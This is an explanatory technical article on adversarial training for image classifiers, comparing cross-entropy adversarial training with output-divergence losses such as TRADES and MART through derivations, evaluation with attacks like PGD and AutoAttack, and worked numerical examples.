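# Output-Divergence and Cross-Entropy Losses in Adversarial Training: TRADES and Its Alternatives

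## What are adversarial examples, and how are networks trained against them?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to stay correct when someone slightly alters its input to cause a mistake. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images into classes. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are, over a set of labelled images. Adversarial training minimises a loss over altered copies of those images, and the alterations are recomputed as the network changes. There are two main ways to write that loss. Cross-entropy adversarial training compares the prediction on the altered image with the true label. Output-divergence losses, of which the 2019 method TRADES is the best known, fit the unaltered image and add a penalty for how much the network's output changes when the image is altered.

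### An image that changes class

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change often made a second network trained on different data misclassify it too. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then shifted its pixel values by 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look identical to a person.

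The shift was not random. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, meaning the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each pixel value changes. They then moved every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raised the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes its success to networks behaving almost linearly over short distances. If each input to a linear unit changes by at most ε, the unit's output can change by up to ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. The possible change in output therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when ε stays fixed.

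Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation mostly cancels itself out, so training on it gives little protection. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25. Networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on randomly perturbed digits did about as badly, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

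### What the attacker may do, and how to keep score

Any claim of robustness needs a stated limit on the attacker. The perturbation set is the collection of inputs that an attacker may substitute for x, usually all points within distance ε of it:

$$B(x) = \{\,x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The subscript ∞ marks the maximum norm, which measures distance by the largest change to any single value. Most results below come from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck", with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same format, with 100 classes of 600 images each. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made both datasets. The usual budget on either is ε = 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 and software rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, so the attacker may raise or lower each colour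 value by at most eight levels. Because a CIFAR image holds 3,072 such values, the linear argument above implies that these small changes can together move a unit by about 96 times the average size of its weights.

Researchers choose ε so that no permitted change should alter the true label. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) write in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, that resisting such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since a real attacker might rotate or recolour a picture instead.

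Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which it classifies every input in the perturbation set correctly. In practice, researchers report the share that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried, which can overestimate robust accuracy because a stronger attack might cause more errors.

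### From scores to losses

For each input a classifier outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The *Softmax Regression* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning gives an example with three classes, cat, chicken and dog, whose logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the prediction is "chicken".

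Cross-entropy measures how badly a predicted distribution p fits a target distribution q:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_j q_j \log p_j$$

In classification, the target is normally a one-hot label y, which puts probability 1 on the true class and 0 on the rest. Every term but the true class's drops out, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.10, about 2.30.

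Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that training minimises in place of the number of errors. The error count changes only when a prediction flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. With base-2 logarithms, cross-entropy is also an upper bound on the error count, because a misclassified image has a true-class probability of at most one half and therefore a loss of at least 1.

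The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions by subtracting from the cross-entropy the part that comes from the target's own uncertainty, its entropy H(q):

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{p_j} = H(q,p) - H(q)$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For a one-hot label the entropy is −1·log 1 plus terms of the form 0·log 0, which by convention count as zero. So H(y) = 0, and

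$$H(y,p) = \mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,p)$$

Cross-entropy against a hard label is a KL divergence from the label to the prediction. The two families of adversarial loss differ in their target. Cross-entropy adversarial training compares the network's prediction on the perturbed input with the label, while TRADES has a term that compares it with the network's prediction on the clean input.

The order of the arguments matters when the loss compares two predictions instead of a label and a prediction. Suppose an attack changes the chicken probabilities from (0.21, 0.69, 0.10) to (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The divergence from the clean prediction to the perturbed one is 1.57, and in the other direction it is 1.14.

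### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work starts from. With θ for the network's weights and L for the loss, usually cross-entropy, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \Big)$$

where the symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over images and their labels. The maximum inside the brackets is the inner maximisation: find the permitted input on which the current network does worst. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that input. Unlike training against a list of known attacks, this states a goal that covers every attack within the budget. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no permitted change to the image can fool the network.

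Training can't find the exact worst-case inputs for a real network, or the exact weights that minimise the loss on them, so it alternates between approximating each. For each batch of images, an attack searches for adversarial examples, and the weight update then treats them as ordinary training data, even though different weights would have led to different examples. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

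### One step of projected gradient descent

The usual attack for the inner maximisation is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the name is standard, although here the search climbs the loss). It starts at a random point in the perturbation set and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point that has left the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. Under the maximum norm the set is a box, and projection just means clipping each value to its own permitted range.

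Suppose a pixel value is originally 100, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2, so the value must stay between 92 and 108. The random start puts it at 105. The gradient there is positive, meaning that a brighter pixel raises the loss, so the attack raises the value to 107. It then recomputes the gradient at the new image. If the gradient is still positive, the next step gives 109, which the projection sets back to 108. If the gradient later turns negative, the value drops to 106. The attack updates all 3,072 values at once, and because each gradient depends on the whole image, the best direction for one pixel can change as the others move. A separate clip keeps every value between 0 and 255.

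Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps in training on CIFAR-10. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, used ten steps of 2/255. Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so a single weight update takes many times as much computation as in ordinary training. Training on a one-step attack such as FGSM takes less computation, but it can fail badly. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe how accuracy against PGD can collapse to nearly 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy against FGSM rises sharply, sometimes past the clean accuracy. The network has fitted the particular points that the one-step attack reaches and is still vulnerable at the points in between. Researchers are still working on methods that need less computation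 and avoid this collapse.

Robust training also needs bigger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image, although the same networks could learn the task from clean data. This is one reason papers in the field report results on WideResNets, image networks named for their depth and width. WRN-28-10, for example, has 28 convolutional layers, each 10 times wider than in the original thin design. Gowal and colleagues count 36 million parameters in WRN-28-10, 186 million in WRN-34-20 and 267 million in WRN-70-16. A comparison between two losses means little if one was used with a larger network.

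### Why robust accuracy is always an upper estimate

A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, because a better one might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and stronger attacks can lower it. For example, one CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

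Computing a network's exact robustness is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and in practice it is infeasible at this scale. Certification methods give lower bounds by proving, for some images, that no permitted change causes a misclassification. But Croce and colleagues note that these bounds are often far below the true robustness, particularly if the network was not trained for certification. Researchers therefore compare upper bounds obtained from attacks, and the comparison is fair only if the attacks are strong against every network in it.

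Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested 49 published networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. AutoAttack runs the attacks in sequence, each on only the images that the network still classifies correctly, and counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail. For all but one network, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the drop was more than ten percentage points.

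The first attack is Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD adds momentum to PGD and adjusts the step size automatically, starting at 2ε. When too few steps increase the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far.

Auto-PGD then runs again with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), because cross-entropy can fail when the logits are large. If the logits in the chicken example are multiplied by 100, the prediction is still "chicken", but its probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The DLR loss divides the gap between the true class's logit and another class's logit by the spread among the largest logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. AutoAttack tries up to nine other classes in turn.

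FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that moves the image across a decision boundary, instead of raising a loss inside the budget. It does this using a linear approximation of the boundary.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses no gradients. It alters square patches of the image at random positions, guided only by the network's output scores. The attack is included because the other three rely on gradients, and a network can have gradient masking, where gradients are uninformative even though adversarial inputs exist.

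Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 defences support using the mixture. The defences are Mądry and colleagues' network, one by Atzmon and colleagues from 2019, and one by Xiao and colleagues from 2020. The figures are percentages of test images, with ε at 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
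| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The gradient attacks agree to within half a percentage point on Mądry and colleagues' network, and Square Attack is the weakest of the four, as is typical of a sound network on CIFAR-10. Atzmon and colleagues' network appears almost fully robust when attacked only with cross-entropy loss. FAB failed on every image for Xiao and colleagues' network, while Square Attack, which uses random search, beat both versions of Auto-PGD by a wide margin, which strongly suggests that the gradients were misleading.

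AutoAttack is still a common test of robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a paper mainly about privacy, uses it to evaluate its networks. Accuracy under AutoAttack is still an upper estimate of a network's true robust accuracy. RobustBench excludes networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop in the prediction step, because standard tests are unreliable on them. Whenever someone finds a stronger attack on a listed network, RobustBench adds the lower accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure.

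## How do the two kinds of loss work, step by step?

Both methods alternate between attacking the training images and updating the weights. Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024), in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, write a separate loss for each stage, one that the attack raises and one that the update lowers, which makes the methods easy to compare. Below, p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the clean image, p(x′) is the list for the perturbed image, and p_y is the entry for the true class.

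### Cross-entropy adversarial training

Here the attack and the update use the same loss, the cross-entropy between the label and the perturbed prediction:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B(x)} -\log p_y(x') \Big]$$

For each batch of images, training goes as follows.

1. Start x′ at a random point in the perturbation set of x.
2. Take K steps of PGD that raise −log p_y(x′).
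3. Hold x′ fixed, average −log p_y(x′) over the batch, and change the weights to lower it.

The attack in step 2 lowers the probability of the labelled class, and the update in step 3 raises it. The procedure doesn't use the clean prediction p(x), and the clean image only fixes the centre of the perturbation set. Clean images still get some protection, because x belongs to its own perturbation set and its loss can't exceed the worst loss in that set.

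One random start per image is usually enough. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, even though the end points lay far apart.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the objective into a term for accuracy and a term for stability. In the form that most later papers use, it is

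$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) \Big]$$

The training loop changes in all three places.

1. Start x′ at x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001.
2. Take K steps of PGD that raise the divergence between p(x) and p(x′).
3. Hold x′ fixed and change the weights to lower the clean cross-entropy plus β times the divergence.

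Only step 3 now uses the label, and only for the clean image. The attack searches for any change in the output, whether or not it lowers the true class's probability. The implementation in *Torchattacks* (2020), a PyTorch library of attacks, accepts labels as an argument but never uses them.

In the original paper, Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ. Their theorems concern two-class problems, where λ is inside the surrogate loss, and they describe the extension to many classes as a heuristic. On CIFAR-10 they used ten attack steps of size 0.007 with ε = 0.031, and set β to 1 or 6. On their code page, they recommend values of β from 1 to 10 and warn that larger values make networks more robust but less accurate. *TASER* (2026) still uses β = 6 to train its TRADES baseline.

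TRADES takes slightly more computation than cross-entropy adversarial training, which runs eleven forward and eleven backward passes per batch with ten attack steps. TRADES adds a forward pass to get the clean prediction for the attack, and its update needs a forward and backward pass for both the clean and adversarial images, instead of only the adversarial one.

### Why the TRADES attack needs a nudge

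Without the noise in step 1, the attack would never move, because of how both losses depend on the logits. If q is a fixed target distribution and p is the softmax of the logits z, the gradient of the cross-entropy H(q, p) with respect to z is p − q. The KL divergence has the same gradient, since it differs from the cross-entropy only by the entropy of q, which doesn't depend on z.

Cross-entropy adversarial training uses the label y as the target, so the gradient with respect to the logits at the clean image is p(x) − y. This is non-zero unless the network already gives the correct label probability 1. TRADES uses p(x) as the target, so at x′ = x the gradient is p(x) − p(x), which is zero in every entry because the divergence is at its minimum there. Back-propagating these zeros gives a zero gradient for every pixel. Since the sign of zero is zero, an attack that starts at the clean image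 stays there for all K steps.

A tiny offset is enough to escape. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, use a standard approximation for small perturbations δ:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F(x)\,\delta$$

F(x) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to each direction of change in the input. The gradient is approximately F(x)δ, so it is zero at δ = 0 and small but non-zero nearby. Its size doesn't matter, because the attack keeps only the sign of each entry and takes a full step. An offset of 0.001 is about a quarter of one pixel level, while the first step moves each pixel by nearly two levels. Multiplying the noise by F(x) also amplifies the directions in which the prediction is most sensitive, so even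 the first step is better than a random one. Virtual adversarial training, an earlier method that also attacks without labels, uses the same property.

### Cross-entropy or KL between the two predictions?

The formula in the original paper differs from the one above. Zhang and colleagues write the second term as a general loss between the two outputs, L(f(X), f(X′))/λ, and choose cross-entropy for L. Later papers and common code use the KL divergence. By the definition of KL,

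$$H\big(p(x),\,p(x')\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) + H\big(p(x)\big)$$

The last term, the entropy of the clean prediction, is constant during the attack because the weights and the clean image stay fixed. Both versions therefore have the same gradient and find the same x′.

During the weight update, p(x) changes too, so its entropy is no longer constant. Minimising the cross-entropy version also pushes down the entropy of the clean prediction, with weight β. This rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is correct. Suppose a network gives the same prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) across the whole perturbation set. The KL term is then zero, as it should be for a stable output. The cross-entropy term is 0.80, or 4.81 after multiplying by β = 6, and the network can lower it only by becoming more confident.

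Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* that the divergence term is easier to minimise in networks with higher entropy, which suggests that this extra push is unhelpful. They add a term to TRADES that raises entropy, whereas the literal cross-entropy version lowers it. Anyone re-implementing TRADES from the formula in the TRADES paper alone would be training on a noticeably different loss.

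### Which direction of KL?

We use KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)), with the clean prediction as the target, as is usual in practice. The original paper leaves the direction open. Its first term lists the prediction before the label, so the same order in the second term would make the perturbed prediction the target, but Zhang and colleagues add that the two can be exchanged. For the cross-entropy version, however, their reason for the random offset implies that the clean prediction is the target. They note that x is a global minimiser of the inner problem with zero gradient, which is true if the clean prediction is the target. If the perturbed prediction were the target, the cross-entropy would be lowest when p(x′) put all its probability on the clean prediction's top class, so x would generally not be a minimiser.

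Published formulas differ in the order of the KL arguments. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) puts the clean prediction first, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) and *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) put the perturbed one first. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) uses both orders. Some of this variation may come from code, because PyTorch's KL function takes the prediction first and the target second, the reverse of the mathematical notation. For example, Torchattacks passes the perturbed output first and the clean output second, which computes KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)).

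The two directions of the KL divergence have nearly the same value when the output changes only slightly, because they share the same quadratic approximation. They differ more when the output changes a lot. The usual direction becomes very large if the perturbed prediction gives almost no probability to a class that the clean prediction favoured. The other becomes large if the perturbed prediction favours a class that the clean prediction gave almost no probability.

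### One image in numbers

In a three-class example, an image belongs to class 1. The network predicts probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on the perturbed one, so the attack has changed the predicted class from 1 to 2. For simplicity, this example uses the same perturbed image for both methods.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cross-entropy | −log 0.4 | 0.916 |
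| Clean cross-entropy | −log 0.7 | 0.357 |
| KL, clean to perturbed | 0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) | 0.208 |
| KL, perturbed to clean | 0.4 log(0.4/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) | 0.234 |
| TRADES loss, β = 1 | 0.357 + 0.208 | 0.565 |
| TRADES loss, β = 6 | 0.357 + 6 × 0.208 | 1.61 |

At β = 1 the TRADES loss is lower than the adversarial cross-entropy. Wu and colleagues prove that this always happens with two classes if the perturbed image is harder to classify than the clean one. They write the adversarial cross-entropy as the KL divergence from the label to the perturbed prediction, KL(y ‖ p(x′)). TRADES instead adds the divergence from the label to the clean prediction and the divergence from the clean prediction to the perturbed one. Because the clean prediction lies between the other two, this sum is smaller than the single divergence. They conclude that TRADES is easier to optimise,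 which lets it use a weight above 1.

The inequality can fail with more than two classes. If an attack moves the prediction from (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), the true class keeps its probability of 0.4 and the adversarial cross-entropy stays at 0.916, but the TRADES loss at β = 1 rises to 1.56. A lower loss at one point is also weak evidence that the loss is easier to minimise, particularly because the ordering reverses at the usual β = 6.

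The gradients are more informative than the totals. The next table shows how each term alone would change each image's three logits in a gradient-descent step of size 1.

| Term | Clean logits | Perturbed logits |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cross-entropy | no direct effect | +0.60, −0.50, −0.10 |
| TRADES, clean cross-entropy | +0.30, −0.20, −0.10 | no direct effect |
| TRADES, 6 × KL | −1.47, +1.35, +0.13 | +1.80, −1.80, 0 |

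Cross-entropy adversarial training pulls only the perturbed image's prediction towards the label, whereas the divergence term in TRADES pulls the clean and perturbed predictions towards each other. In this example, the divergence term moves the perturbed prediction towards class 1, the true class, but moves the clean prediction away from it. The clean cross-entropy pulls the other way with a force of only 0.30, so the net effect on the clean logit of the true class is −1.17. The two forces would balance at a β of about 1.2. Both images pass through the same weights, so a real update will not move the logits by exactly these amounts. But the table shows how a large β can reduce confidence on clean images, because lowering the clean prediction is one way to make the two predictions agree.

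### When the network is steadily wrong

Now suppose the same image gets the prediction (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and no permitted perturbation changes it, so the model is wrong everywhere in the perturbation set. The KL term and its gradient are both zero. Only the clean cross-entropy, which is −log 0.2 or 1.61, corrects the mistake. Cross-entropy adversarial training also has a loss of 1.61 here, but it computes the gradient at the perturbed image.

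No one trains a classifier on the divergence term alone, because a network that gave every image the same output would have a divergence of zero and be useless.

In this case, the literal cross-entropy version would also make the network more confident in the wrong class. At β = 6, its entropy term pulls that class's logit up by 1.87, while the clean cross-entropy pulls it down by only 0.70. KL has no such entropy term, so nothing opposes the clean cross-entropy's correction.

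KL causes a different problem when the network misclassifies the clean image but an attack can change its answer. Let the clean prediction be (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) again, and let the attack find a point where the network predicts (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which is correct. A TRADES attack can reach such a point because it searches for any change in the prediction and doesn't use the label. The divergence is 0.208, as before, and the update pulls the correct prediction towards the incorrect one. *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (2022) warns that aligning the two predictions gives the wrong guidance when the network misclassifies the clean image, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) also lists this as a known problem of TRADES. The clean term should reduce this problem as training goes on, but on hard datasets robust networks misclassify a substantial share of their training images.

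### MART, a hybrid

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy adversarial training until it classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They selected the 13% that it got wrong and an equal number that it got right, then retrained the network several times, treating one group differently each time.

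Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed during retraining cut robust accuracy sharply, while leaving the correctly classified images unperturbed made little difference. Weakening the attack on the misclassified images to a single FGSM step also had little effect. Adding a KL term like the one in TRADES to the loss minimised on those images raised robustness significantly. The same term also helped on the correctly classified images, but less.

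The resulting method is misclassification-aware adversarial training, or MART. Its attack is the ordinary one, PGD on the cross-entropy with the label. Its update minimises

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the perturbed image. The second penalises the most probable wrong class, which widens the margin between it and the true class. Wang and colleagues call these two terms together boosted cross-entropy. The third is the TRADES divergence weighted by 1 − p_y(x), which is near 1 when the network gives the true class little probability on the clean image and near 0 when the network is confidently right. Here λ multiplies the divergence, so it corresponds to β, not to the λ in the TRADES paper, and it is usually set to 5.

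For the image in the worked example, MART's boosted cross-entropy is 0.916 + 0.693 = 1.61. The weight on the divergence is 0.3, so with λ = 5 the divergence term adds 0.31 and the total is 1.92. For the steadily wrong image, the boosted cross-entropy is 1.61 + 1.20 = 2.81 and the divergence is zero. MART corrects the model's prediction on this image through the label at the perturbed point, as cross-entropy adversarial training does.

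Critics of TRADES say that its divergence term does harm on misclassified images, yet MART concentrates the same term on exactly those images. The different attacks probably explain most of this apparent conflict. A MART attack uses the label and pushes the true class's probability down, so it should seldom find a perturbed image that the network classifies better than the clean one. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.2 on the clean image and 0.05 on the perturbed one, pulling the perturbed prediction towards the clean one raises the true class's probability. The clean prediction is also an easier target than the label, which the network can't match even without a perturbation. The cross-entropy on the perturbed image then supplies the rest of the correction. Wang and colleagues tried replacing the cross-entropy in the MART attack with KL and saw no benefit.

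### The wider family

Output-divergence losses differ in what they compare and how they measure the distance. TRADES and MART compare probabilities. Others compare logits, as adversarial logit pairing did in 2018, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers a network computes in a layer before the logits.

The choice matters because each stage discards information. Suppose a perturbation changes the logits from (10, 0, 0) to (5, 0, 0). The squared distance is 25, but the probability of class 1 falls only from 0.9999 to 0.987, and the KL divergence is 0.013. A loss on logits penalizes this change heavily, while a loss on probabilities barely penalizes it. A loss on logits also penalizes adding the same constant to every logit, which changes no probability. Similarly, a loss on embeddings penalizes changes that don't affect the logits. With an embedding of 512 numbers and ten classes, the embedding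 can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit.

Methods also differ in how they measure distance. *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (2021) replaces KL with the Fisher–Rao distance, the length of the shortest path between two distributions, measured using the Fisher information. This distance is symmetric, so the order of the distributions doesn't matter. In the worked example it is 0.664, and half its square is 0.22, which lies between the two KL values. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* adds a term that compares the outputs on different adversarial examples using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. Al-Najjar and colleagues test both KL on probabilities and squared error on logits. They train the student on clean and perturbed inputs to match the outputs of a second network, which was trained on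 clean images, and they use no labels in the student's loss.

Some variants compare the two predictions indirectly. Wu and colleagues apply their splitting argument a second time. They save an image x\* from partway through the PGD attack and replace the single divergence with KL(p(x) ‖ p(x\*)) + KL(p(x\*) ‖ p(x′)). The attack already produces x\*, so finding it takes no extra attack steps.

The divergence can also be used only in the attack. Wei and colleagues point out that an attack on the cross-entropy can raise the loss without changing the top class. In one of their two methods, the attack therefore maximises cross-entropy plus KL, and the model is then trained with plain cross-entropy on a mix of clean and perturbed images. This is nearly the reverse of MART, which attacks with cross-entropy and uses the divergence in the update.

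The table summarises the main designs, with H for cross-entropy, p for the clean prediction and p′ for the perturbed one.

| Method | The attack raises | The update lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy adversarial training | H(y, p′) | H(y, p′) |
| TRADES | KL(p ‖ p′) | H(y, p) + β KL(p ‖ p′) |
| MART | H(y, p′) | boosted cross-entropy on p′ + λ(1 − p_y) KL(p ‖ p′) |
| Adversarial logit pairing | H(y, p′) | cross-entropy on p and p′ + distance between logits |
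| Al-Najjar and colleagues, logit version | squared error between logits | squared error between logits + β × squared error of each from the second network's logits |
| Wei and colleagues, combined attack | H(y, p′) + KL(p ‖ p′) | H(y, p) and H(y, p′), averaged |

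## Why is a change in output easier to analyse than a cross-entropy?

Theorists who study adversarial training often replace the cross-entropy with a simpler loss. In *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023) used the largest distance between a network's outputs on a clean input and a perturbed version of it. They note that TRADES and other strong methods use a loss of this kind, which they call "theoretically simpler to analyze" than the cross-entropy. This is true in some settings but not others, and the case of very small perturbations shows why.

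### Three losses under a small perturbation

The Jacobian J of a network is a table of slopes, with one row for each logit and one column for each input value. Each entry is the rate at which that logit changes as that input value changes. A small perturbation δ therefore moves the logits z by about Jδ. If the attacker has a budget ε in the 2-norm (ordinary straight-line distance), the largest squared change in the logits is

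$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \varepsilon^2\,\sigma_{\max}(J)^2$$

where σ_max(J), the largest singular value, is the greatest factor by which J can stretch a vector. Neither the label nor the network's prediction appears in this formula.

The KL divergence compares probabilities, so the softmax comes in as well. The matrix F(x) in the approximation ½δᵀF(x)δ factorises as JᵀFJ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher matrix of the softmax alone. Wei and colleagues show that the worst perturbation in the 2-norm points along the eigenvector of JᵀFJ with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, which gives

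$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \;\approx\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}(J^\top F J)$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, JᵀFJ is a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix, but its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of a 10-by-10 matrix, so Wei and colleagues decompose only the smaller one.

The cross-entropy has a slope at the clean input, so its first-order growth is linear in ε:

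$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta) \;\approx\; -\log p_y(x) + \varepsilon\,\|J^\top(p-y)\|_*$$

The star marks the dual norm, which measures how much a linear function can change within a given budget. The dual of the 2-norm is the 2-norm itself, and the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers*, derive this expansion and note that under the maximum norm the perturbation that attains it is the FGSM step.

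One example is a small network with two inputs and three classes. The first input raises logit 1 at a rate of 3, the second raises logit 2 at a rate of 1, and logit 3 never changes. The attacker can change the input by at most 0.1 in 2-norm.

| Prediction | True class | Squared logit change | KL | Growth in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 1 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.092 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 2 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.225 |
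| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.006 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 2 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.310 |

The slopes and the squared logit change are the same in every row. The KL divergence doesn't depend on the label, but it falls by a factor of eleven when the network becomes more confident, because F shrinks as the probabilities approach 0 and 1. The growth in cross-entropy varies about fifty-fold. It depends on both how steep the network is and how far its prediction is from the label.

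Carrying the cross-entropy expansion one step further shows how closely the losses are related. Within a region where the network is linear,

$$-\log p_y(x+\delta) \;\approx\; -\log p_y(x) + \delta^\top J^\top(p-y) + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top J^\top F J\,\delta$$

The last term is the KL approximation, so adversarial cross-entropy contains the quantity that TRADES penalises, plus a linear term that depends on the label. TRADES has no linear term because its target is p(x), which makes the coefficient p − p = 0.

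### Linear regression by hand

Linear regression has no softmax and its Jacobian is the same everywhere, so every step is exact. Take a model that predicts w·x with weights w = (3, 4), whose length is 5, and let the attacker move x by at most ε = 0.1 in the 2-norm. The prediction can then move by at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the squared output change is 0.25 at every input. An output-change loss for this model is the clean squared error plus a penalty:

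$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \beta\,\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$$

This is ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights, and it has an explicit solution:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + n\beta\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where X holds one training input per row.

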